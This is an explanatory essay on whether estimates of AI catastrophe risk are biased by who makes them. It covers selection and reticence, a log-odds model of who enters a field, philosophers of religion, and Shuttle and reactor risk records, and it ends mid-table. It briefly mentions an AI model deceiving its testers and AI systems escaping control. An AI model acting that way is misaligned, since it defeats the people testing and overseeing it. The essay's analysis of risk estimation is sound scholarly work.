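# Whether AI Catastrophe Estimates Are Biased by Who Makes Them, and in Which Direction

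## The dispute over who estimates AI risk

An AI catastrophe estimate is the probability a person or group assigns to AI causing a disaster on the largest scale, usually by some date. Researchers and journalists call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The main surveys of AI researchers include questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Here, "extinction-level outcome" means either one.

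People and groups who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe disagree enormously. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, has put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, has said 10% to 20%, but also that anyone who offers such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling". Part of the spread arises because some estimators use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

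Nearly all estimates of AI risk come from people who chose to work on AI or its dangers, or who agreed to answer a survey about it. Skeptics argue that worry draws people into those groups and inflates the estimates. Others argue that enthusiasm, money and professional caution push the estimates down. The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), backed Coxon in a post that put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took the post for either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Hubinger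 has a career in safety and an employer with a product to sell, so both theories of bias apply to him. His estimate would be too high under the first and too low under the second.

### Judgment in place of a count

Most everyday risk figures come from counting. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. When events are too rare to count, a good theory can sometimes provide an estimate. No asteroid has ended a civilization in recorded history, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture.

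Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that AI forecasters lack a relevant reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but in their view none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes the same complaint about expertise, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. The estimates therefore reflect how each forecaster weighs the arguments, with no count or tested theory to support them.

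More data would not automatically help. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives the example of terrorism, which has far better records than AI. Researchers listed over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years and found that deaths per attack follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll cuts the frequency by a constant factor. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a very slight downward bend would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. AI risk is even harder to estimate this way, because AI has killed far fewer people than terrorism has, and those deaths would describe present systems, while the worry is about future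 ones.

When there is so little to constrain a guess, the way a question is asked can change the answer enormously. titotal recounts a test in which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, asked college graduates for the percentage chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, then asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

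Waiting for outcomes won't show who estimates extinction risk well either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting testable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline. The term "superforecaster" comes from his work and means a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting for the deadline is of little use when the prediction is human extinction. Forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Those forecasts can eventually be checked, but using them to estimate the risk of extinction requires further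 judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction mostly reflect the beliefs forecasters already held, because there is so little evidence that could change anyone's mind. If they are right, the estimates depend a good deal on who makes them.

### The terms

Selection occurs when people's views affect whether they become estimators. A pollster who asks marathon finishers whether running is enjoyable has a selected sample, even if every runner answers honestly.

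The view that matters most in the AI debate is prior concern, or worry about AI risk that a person held before joining the field or answering a survey. A fire inspector who has feared fire since their childhood home burned down did not learn that fear in training, but it may still be reasonable. Similarly, selection for people who were already worried about AI does not by itself prove that a group's estimates are too high.

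Nonresponse bias is error that arises when people who do not answer a survey differ in their views from those who do. Hotel comment cards have this bias because guests with complaints fill them in and contented guests don't. A low response rate alone does not cause the error, since the people who don't respond must also hold different views.

Reticence means withholding or softening a warning for fear of professional, legal or social consequences. An employee who expects a project to fail but tells the boss only that the schedule looks "a bit tight" is being reticent. Reticence is different from selection, which changes who speaks in the first place.

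The direction of a group's bias, also called its sign, is whether the group's typical estimate is above or below the true risk. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is still useful if its owner knows to subtract two kilos, but not if the owner knows only that the scale is off and can't tell whether to add or subtract.

### The case that the numbers run high, and the case that they run low

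The argument that the estimates are inflated begins with career choice. The people who go to work on the danger are mostly those who find it convincing, so a poll of specialists mostly counts the convinced. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length a passage in which Philip Trammell describes how this filter repeats. People who are unimpressed by the first round of arguments leave, so only the rest hear the second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the deepest arguments believe them, even if most members of a random group would not after hearing them all. When the case is a long chain of plausible steps, skeptics drop out at different steps, and each skeptic's objection looks wrong to almost everyone who has heard the reply to it, so believers end up feeling very secure.

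Social factors can add to this. Narayanan and Kapoor write that stating a high p(doom) seems to have become a way of showing identity and commitment in the AI safety community. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) likens a skeptic at a conference on advanced AI to a visitor at a religious service of another faith. This is one person's impression, but skeptics who feel this way probably do not return often, so their objections do not get the years of refinement that people worried about AI give their own arguments.

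However, Trammell's filter would work just as well on a true claim. Raemon, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, at first held off accepting the case for AI risk, suspecting that clever people can argue for anything. Raemon came to accept it over four years, partly because the critics did not seem to understand the main points. Finding the objections weak is some evidence for the claim, but less than it seems if the people with the best objections left early.

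Those who think the estimates are too low point first to the people building AI. Engineers have often understated the hazards of what they build, and AI companies have clear reasons to do the same. Investors press them to build fast, and in the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of the leading companies described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. A high estimate is also awkward for the person who gives it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% and continue to develop AI. Anyone in that position who privately believed the risk was 40% would find it harder to justify the next product launch, and could avoid the problem by giving a lower figure or none.

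Selection can also push estimates down, which is the opposite of the bias skeptics complain about. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) admits that he resisted thinking about the subject, partly from fear that a high estimate would bring moral duties he preferred to avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. People who avoid the subject for this reason never give estimates, and some of their estimates would have been high.

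More than a thousand employees signed the public warning *Pacing the Frontier*, so fear for their jobs has not silenced everyone. This weakens the simple version of the argument that estimates understate the risk. Commercial interest may not lower estimates either, if alarming numbers make a product seem powerful, as those who accused Anthropic of fear marketing assumed.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find the reasons less persuasive and set them aside. They argue that because advocates use high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom, the burden of proof lies with whoever offers those estimates. That is a defensible rule for deciding who has to make their case to a government, but it does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low, because an estimate can fail to meet a burden of proof and still be too low. Both arguments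 could also be right, since safety teams may be made up of worried people who tone down what they say in public out of caution.

### Three ways of becoming an estimator

Separate processes select people into AI research, into AI safety work and into a survey's list of respondents, and a bias in one is weak evidence about the others. Both sides tend to speak of "AI experts" as if a single process had selected them.

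Most AI researchers probably entered the field out of enthusiasm for the technology. Few scientists would devote their careers to a technology they expected to kill them, which suggests that researchers as a group lean toward low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a similar motive but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that someone who believes AI is that powerful can rationally see a serious chance that it does harm. Knowing why people enter the field is not enough to tell whether enthusiasm for AI's benefits lowers their estimates more than belief in its power raises them.

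Worry about AI probably draws people into AI safety work. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers, Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so worry was not his only motive. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the surveyed AI experts who were least familiar with safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the subject may raise concern, or concern may lead people to study it, and a single survey is consistent with both explanations.

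Estimates of AI risk can also be biased by who chooses to answer surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a much-quoted median of 5% from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), for which the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not take part because she generally ignores strangers who email her asking for more work. Refusals like Dietterich's bias a survey directly because they stem from opinions about its subject, whereas refusals like Mitchell's bias it only if busy people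 hold different views from those who reply. Mitchell suspects that junior researchers and people keen to make themselves heard are more likely to reply.

Groups that formed in different ways can give very different estimates. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, organizers asked the audience a question adapted from ESPAI before the talk. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people had chosen to attend. But the share of the gap due to selection is unknown, because the Harvard question added the word "unimpeded", the audience picked from ranges while the researchers wrote in numbers, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

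### Why the direction matters

Suppose a government prohibits any project with more than a 1% chance of an extinction-level outcome, and one project's risk is estimated at 5%. If selection doubled the estimate, the corrected figure is 2.5%, which is still over the limit, so correcting for selection doesn't change the decision. If selection multiplied the estimate by ten, the corrected figure is 0.5% and the project goes ahead. If reticence halved the estimate, the corrected figure is 10%, ten times the limit.

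As a rough test, a complaint about bias should change a decision only if correcting the bias would move the estimate across the limit. The estimate here is five times the limit, so the project could go ahead only if the estimate were inflated more than fivefold. Showing that worried people are overrepresented does not establish inflation that large. If the estimate were instead below the limit, at 0.6% say, correcting for inflation would not change the decision. But if reticence had halved the figure, the corrected estimate would be 1.2%, which would stop the project.

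Governments have not adopted a limit of this kind, but researchers have studied how much AI risk is acceptable. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what maximum probability of doom a benevolent planner should tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of people in the national security field, 61% judged the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe to be at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. How many of them would change their answer if their estimates were corrected for bias depends on whether the correction raised or lowered the estimates, and on how far above the threshold they were.

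Both distortions can also affect the same estimate. If selection had inflated the estimate tenfold and reticence had then halved it to 5%, the corrected figure would be 1%, right at the limit.

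## How selection can shift an average estimate

Selection inflates a group's average estimate more when the decision to join is more closely correlated with a person's view of the risk, and when fewer people join. A small statistical model quantifies both effects.

### The entry model

The model measures opinions in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.94 and 2% has −3.89. As percentages, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 both look close to zero, but their log-odds are far apart. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

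Suppose that, before anyone joins the field, the views of everyone who might join are normally distributed in log-odds, with mean m and standard deviation s. If m corresponds to 2% and s is 1.5, about two-thirds of these people put the risk between 0.5% and 8%.

Each person has a motive for joining, a single number that combines worry, curiosity, salary, friends in the field and anything else that matters. Motives also form a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a person joins when their motive exceeds a threshold z. The correlation between motive and view is r. When r is 1, only the people with the highest estimates join, and when r is 0, views on risk are unrelated to who joins.

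The average motive among the entrants is λ(z), which is the height of the normal curve at z divided by the share of the population above z. Someone whose motive lies λ standard deviations above average holds a view that lies, on average, r·λ standard deviations above average. Each standard deviation of views is worth s in log-odds, so the entrants' mean view is

m + r·s·λ(z)

The mean for people who stay out shifts in the opposite direction. It is m minus r·s times the ratio of the curve's height at z to the share of the population below z.

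If r = 1 and people join when they put the risk above 5%, the threshold in log-odds is −2.94. That is 0.95, or 0.63 standard deviations (z = 0.63), above the population mean of −3.89. The normal curve has a height of 0.327 there, and 26.4% of the population lies above that point, so λ = 0.327 / 0.264 = 1.24. The entrants' mean is −3.89 + 1.5 × 1.24 = −2.03, which corresponds to a risk of 11.6%. The people who stay out have a mean of −4.56, or 1.0%.

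The figure reported for the entrants also depends partly on how their estimates are summarized. Their median is just under 10%, but the ordinary average is about 14% because a few very high estimates raise it. A journalist could correctly report the same group's estimate as 10%, 12% or 14%.

### One population, two camps

In this example, a single population with a single spread of opinion has divided into a field whose estimates centre near 12% and a remainder whose estimates centre near 1%. Nobody reasoned badly or learned anything on joining the field. Selection alone produced the gap, though an outsider who met the two groups separately would probably attribute it to what the field knows or to how its members influence each other.

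The same population could also supply a group whose estimates lean low. If enthusiasm draws people into building AI, so that r is −0.3, and 26% of the population again joins, the builders' estimates would centre near 1.2%. Reluctance like Gowers's would also lower r, because it keeps out some people with high estimates.

People rarely choose a career out of worry alone, so r = 1 is an extreme case. If r is 0.3 and the same share joins, the entrants' estimates centre near 3.4% and the others' near 1.6%, a much smaller gap. There is little direct evidence on the real value of r. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reported a correlation of 0.47 between how much participants knew about AI and how important they thought it was, and suggested that people study AI partly because they think it matters. This is a rough guide at best, because importance is different from the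 probability of catastrophe, and some participants may have come to think AI important because they had studied it.

The share of people who join matters as much as the correlation. The table gives the centre of each group when 26% of the population joins and when 1% does, with m and s unchanged.

| Correlation r | Entrants (26% join) | Others (26% join) | Entrants (1% join) | Others (1% join) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
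| 1 | 11.6% | 1.0% | 53% | 1.9% |
| 0.47 | 4.7% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

A field that takes one person in a hundred can reach an average estimate of 12% with a moderate correlation between worry and joining, while a field that takes one in four needs a perfect correlation. So a high average does not show how strongly worry drives people into a field, and a small field can have a high average even if most of its members joined mainly for other reasons.

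The hypothetical project with an estimated risk of 5% and a legal limit of 1% could go ahead only if selection had inflated the estimate more than fivefold. Multiplying the odds by five takes an r of about 0.87 when 26% join, but only 0.4 when 1% join. AI safety research is a small field, so skeptics can suspect fivefold inflation without believing that its members joined purely out of fear. They do need the rest of the model to hold, including a spread of opinion (s) as wide as 1.5 in log-odds, because halving s would halve the shift in log-odds.

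### Two parts of a group's error

The model compares entrants with the population they came from. The dispute about bias concerns the distance between entrants and the truth. In log-odds, the relation between the two is simple addition:

group − truth = (group − population) + (population − truth)

The first part is the selection gap, and the second is the population's error. In the example with r = 1, the selection gap is +1.86 whatever the true risk is. If the true risk is 2%, the population's average estimate is correct and the entrants' whole excess is error. If the true risk is 11.6%, the entrants' average is correct and the population's is too low by 1.86. If the true risk is 30%, the entrants' average is still too low by 1.19, although selection pushed it up.

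Even a perfect study of who joins the field would leave the direction of the bias open. Dated records of every potential AI safety researcher's opinions since adolescence would let us measure the selection gap precisely, but not the population's error. That error depends on how dangerous AI is, which we can't learn from records of opinions.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about progress in AI seem more likely to enter the field, so experts should expect human-level AI sooner than other people do. This is the same reasoning as the entry model. But AI Impacts also concludes that experts probably underestimate the time remaining, perhaps by decades. That conclusion also requires that people outside the field be roughly right about the date. If outsiders expect human-level AI much too late, selection for optimism could bring the experts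 closer to the truth.

The selection gap also depends on the population used for comparison, so a claim that safety researchers are "unrepresentative" needs to specify which population they don't represent. The median AI researcher in ESPAI gave 5%, and an estimate of 12% has odds about two and a half times higher. The college graduates who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 30 million, and the odds for 12% are about four million times higher than that.

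### Joining because of error, and joining because of evidence

People can hold high estimates because they are anxious by temperament, or because they know something about the risk. In a town below an old dam, the typical resident might put the chance of a collapse at 2%, while members of the dam safety committee put it at 12%. If the committee attracts people who worry about everything, the typical resident's figure is probably better. If people joined after they saw water seeping through the wall, the committee's figure is better, and averaging it with everyone else's would make it worse. The values of r, s and λ could be the same in both cases.

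In most real groups, knowledge and temperament would both contribute to the shift. Suppose half of the entrants' shift of 1.86 comes from knowledge that the rest of the population lacks, and half from temperament. If the population's view is otherwise sound, the right correction is to subtract 0.93, which lowers the estimate from 11.6% to 4.9%. Subtracting the full 1.86 would also remove the half that comes from knowledge.

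Even real evidence can be a biased sample. Suppose every resident inspects one stretch of the dam, chosen at random, and those who find a crack join the committee. None of the members exaggerates, but their evidence leaves out the sound stretches, so pooling the whole town's findings would give a better estimate. Similarly, an AI researcher who watches a model deceive its testers may move into safety work, while a colleague whose tests turn up nothing alarming carries on as before, and each would be drawing a fair conclusion from what they had seen.

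Knowing what people believed before they entered the field helps to separate these cases. If they already put the risk at 12% before they studied the subject, study did not produce the figure. If they arrived at 2% and rose to 12%, something in the field changed their minds, although that could be their colleagues' views as well as the evidence. Few surveys of AI researchers record what they thought before they entered the field, but there is better information about another field that faces the same complaint.

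### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are far more likely to believe in God than other philosophers. De Cruz (2018) compiles the figures in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*. In the first PhilPapers survey (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014), 72.3% of specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers, though only 47 of the 931 philosophers surveyed were specialists. Later surveys with more specialists put the shares at 73.1% compared with 23.9%, and 60.5% compared with 15%.

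Some believers have cited this as expert support for their view. A 2009 post on the blog What's Wrong with the World argued that those most likely to know what they are talking about on the subject overwhelmingly believe in God, and reminded atheist philosophers of their own advice to trust experts. The first question from a commenter was how to account for people who choose philosophy of religion because they already believe that religion is fundamentally important. Arguments about the authority of AI safety researchers tend to follow the same pattern, with an appeal to their expertise followed by the question of how to account for people who enter the field because they already believe AI risk is important.

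A survey by De Cruz offers some evidence on whether belief or specialisation came first. De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had specialised and whether their beliefs had changed. Of the whole sample, 61.1% were theists, and 43.9% mentioned religious upbringing or identity as a reason for entering the field. A third mentioned philosophical interest, and only 7.2%, all Christians, said they wanted to bear witness or defend a faith. Seventeen people had moved from belief to unbelief or agnosticism, and 13 had moved the other way.

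If studying the arguments had made these specialists theists, conversions to belief should have outnumbered losses of it. They did not, so most of the theists in the sample must have been theists before they began. The evidence is limited because respondents volunteered through a mailing list and blogs and described their own pasts from memory. People who lost their faith may also have left for other branches of philosophy, where De Cruz's survey would not have reached them. Their absence would make the survey overstate how much study favors theism, so it is not a reason to think that study produced the theists.

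Prior belief also seems to influence how specialists judge the arguments. De Cruz cites experiments in which theists gave higher ratings to arguments for God's existence, and atheists to arguments against it. A large gap can therefore last a long time among trained and careful people. Selection explains why the specialists differ from their colleagues, but it would explain this equally well if they were right, so none of this settles whether God exists.

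The comparison makes one skeptical claim about AI more plausible, that people in one field can disagree enormously with those in neighbouring fields without knowing anything the others don't. It is a weaker guide to how long such a gap will last. The central arguments about God are mostly old, and no experiment next year will add much to them, whereas AI researchers get new systems to test every few months, so those who joined with mistaken views have more chances to discover their mistakes.

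### Which arguments people hear, and from whom

Selection can work on arguments as well as on people. In his account of the repeated filter, which Noosphere89 quotes, Philip Trammell treats an argument's apparent strength as its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who find one round of argument convincing enough to stay for the next are therefore more likely than average to have overrated it. If a case has five rounds and each convinces 60% of those who hear it, fewer than 8% of the original audience will remain after the fifth, all of them convinced.

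In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, a writer called 1a3orn adds that a bad early argument can protect later ones from criticism. Advance-fee fraudsters are thought to tell implausible stories on purpose, to drive away careful readers and leave the ones who might pay. Similarly, a movement whose opening claims put off its best critics will face fewer refutations of its other claims, whether or not anyone planned it. This may have applied to AI risk when the subject sounded like science fiction, but it applies less now that critics have professional reasons to read the arguments to the end.

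A related complaint is that a small and able community has spent years working out reasons to expect an AI catastrophe, while no community has put the same effort into reasons to expect none. Someone who hears the case and decides that the risk is below one in a million has no reason to make a career of saying so. A policy specialist who expects ordinary regulation to handle the risk will go back to working on ordinary regulation. If asked for an objection on the spot, that specialist would probably give one that the safety community answered long ago, but five years of full-time work might produce one that is much harder to answer.

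Like Trammell's filter, an imbalance of effort can favour a true claim as easily as a false one. Biologists, for example, are right about evolution and have also prepared answers to creationists' objections. The imbalance matters less as a debate gets older, because later arguments rarely change as much as early ones did, and a newcomer can by then read the main arguments on both sides.

The part of the complaint that holds up is that people should give less weight to the experience of winning arguments. Someone who estimates a 90% chance of catastrophe mainly because every critic they have met had a bad objection should lower that estimate, perhaps by a lot. Someone who estimates 10% after working through a particular mechanism by which AI systems could escape control has less reason to change their estimate. The complaint doesn't show what either estimate should be instead.

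Readers add a further filter when they decide whom to take seriously. A common rule is to listen only to people who have shown that they can reason carefully about strange futures. This rule partly selects experts by their conclusions, because people who think the future will be fairly normal have little reason to demonstrate this skill. An economist who cares about taxes may never have written about superintelligence, just as an AI safety researcher may never have written about taxes, and this doesn't show that either can't think well. People who consider the risk negligible also tend not to publish estimates of it.

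In the entry model, the entrants' estimates centre near 12%. If the public heard only from the half with the higher estimates, the estimates it heard would centre near 19%. If newspapers and committees instead preferred guests who sound moderate, the public figure would fall below 12%. Both preferences surely exist, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

Defenders of the high estimates argue that selection also affects general forecasters, whom skeptics often treat as a neutral group against which to judge safety researchers. A forecaster who became convinced that AI was likely to kill everyone might well leave forecasting to work on AI safety. The remaining forecasters would be the ones who were not convinced, which would lower the group's average estimate.

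This is correct about the direction, but the effect is likely to be small. Under the model, if 26% of forecasters leave and r = 1, the centre of the remaining estimates falls from 2% to 1.0%. If 1% leave, it falls only to 1.9%, even though the leavers' estimates centre above 50%. Selection shifts the estimates of a small group that people join much more than those of the large group they leave. Departures could explain a big gap only if safety work had taken a large share of all forecasters, or nearly all of the worried ones from a small pool.

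### Errors in the model behind an estimate

There is one correction whose direction is known in advance, but it works only for very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated risk is conditional on the calculation being sound. Suppose a scientific report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. What the report has established is the chance of catastrophe if its argument is right. The full probability needs another term:

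P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In the paper's example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

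The same arithmetic applies to a one-in-a-million estimate of AI catastrophe. Suppose the reasoning behind it has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case would be 1%. The sound case contributes slightly less than one in a million, and the unsound case contributes 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The total is about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is unsound.

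A 1% chance of a serious mistake is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also point to hospitals, where staff give the wrong dose of a drug in roughly 1% to 2% of cases despite the obvious stakes. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. If each of these has a 99% chance of being adequate given the ones before it, the argument has about a 3% chance of failing somewhere.

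The weak point is the risk assigned to the unsound branch. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to arguments that rely on attaching a modest-looking probability, such as 1%, to an extraordinary claim without substantial new evidence. The objection partly applies here. If the risk in the unsound branch were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the total would be about two in a million, only twice the original estimate. If it were one in a million, the total would not change. The hundredfold increase therefore depends on the 1% figure, which needs a defense. Still, keeping the one-in-a-million estimate requires claiming to know that the risk would stay tiny even if the reasoning about it were wrong, which is a demanding claim about a technology with no close precedent.

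Correcting a tiny estimate can change a group's average substantially, particularly when the averaging is done in log-odds. Suppose nine people say 10% and a tenth says one in a million. Their average in log-odds is 3.4%. If the tenth person allows for a flaw in their reasoning and moves to one in 10,000, the average becomes 5.2%. The tenth person still thinks the risk is very low, but the group's average has risen by about half.

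The argument doesn't show whether an estimate of 10% should be raised or lowered. If p is the estimate, q is the risk if the reasoning is unsound, and c is the chance that it is unsound, the correction is c × (q − p). This is almost always upward when p is one in a million, because almost any plausible q is larger, but when p is 10%, q could easily be higher or lower. Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a probability in an arbitrary case, and that it would lower an extremely high one. Their argument raises estimates only because they chose to examine extremely low ones. For moderate estimates they expect a negligible effect, such as a change from 10% to 10.001%.

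Most prominent estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are moderate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) relies on this to answer the charge of "Pascal's mugging", which means using a minute probability of an enormous disaster to justify almost any demand. It argues that the charge fails because the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a fair defence, but people who estimate 10% cannot also appeal to the upward push that applies to estimates of one in a million.

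The effect on a 10% estimate is not always negligible either. The reasoning behind an AI forecast is much less secure than a physics calculation, and a 50% chance that it is unsound would not be absurd. If the risk given unsound reasoning were 1%, the corrected estimate would be 5.5%. If it were 50%, the corrected estimate would be 30%. To choose between those two values, a forecaster has to judge how dangerous AI would be if the best available argument about it were unsound, and people disagree about that for the same reasons their original estimates differed.

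## The direction of error in past hazard estimates

Measuring the error in a group's estimate requires comparing it with outcomes, not just with other people's opinions. Engineers and officials have estimated the odds of rocket and reactor failures and warned about chemicals and epidemics, and many of the outcomes are now known. Builders' estimates of risk have mostly been too low. Public warnings have a more mixed record, and AI safety researchers resemble the people who issue them at least as much as they resemble people who build rockets.

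### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* recorded estimates of the chance that a flight would lose the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

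Evidence against management's figure existed before the accident. NASA's range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on Challenger, and 121 of them had failed. Feynman thought a fair failure rate for mature rockets was 1 in 50, and doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

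Managers also treated earlier successes as proof of safety. On previous flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. One ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which rings failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had intended no erosion at all. Even if a new bridge stays standing under its expected load, its design has failed if that load cracks a beam a third of the way through.

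Shuttles flew 135 times before the program ended in 2011, and NASA lost two of them, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 loss in 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, and 39% if it had been the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

NASA later recalculated the risk of the early shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how analysts combined the latest risk model with knowledge gained from 30 years of flights to calculate the risk at important points in the program, starting with the first launch. According to a Space News report copied on collectSPACE, a space history website, the risk of catastrophe was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's final flight.

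Those odds imply between two and three losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA lost one. At those odds, NASA had about a one-in-four chance of losing one or none, so it may have been a little lucky, or the new figures may be a little high. If the new figures are right, even the pessimistic engineers underestimated the risk of flights at the time by a factor of ten, although their figure was close to the average for the whole program.

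The Shuttle was not unusual in this. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed far more often on their early flights than formal risk assessments predicted. Those assessments typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many early faults.

The highest estimate was not always the best, though. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center, which was buying the engines, said 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA management again said 1 in 100,000. The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. If the risk had been 2 in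 100 per flight, the chance of that record would have been only 7%, so the top of the consultant's range was probably too high, unless later improvements to the engines explain the record. The record provides little basis for choosing between 1 in 300 and 1 in 10,000, because 135 flights without such a loss would be quite likely at either rate.

### Nuclear reactors

Reactor designers estimate accident rates with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and multiply the probabilities along each sequence. Backup systems make the resulting probabilities very small. In 1966 General Electric reported a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years.

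Multiplying this way assumes that the failures are independent. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 1-in-10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them.

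The table compares predictions of core damage with the accidents that have happened. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The worldwide data run to the end of 2012.

| Prediction or record | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|
| Prediction for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam, India | 1 in 10 million reactor-years |
| Westinghouse's prediction for its AP1000 | 1 in 2 million |
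| Areva's prediction for its EPR | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Median assessment of operating US plants | 1 in 20,000 |
| US record (1 accident) | 1 in 3,840 |
| World record, with Fukushima as one accident (6) | 1 in 2,541 |
| World record, with Fukushima as three accidents (8) | 1 in 1,906 |

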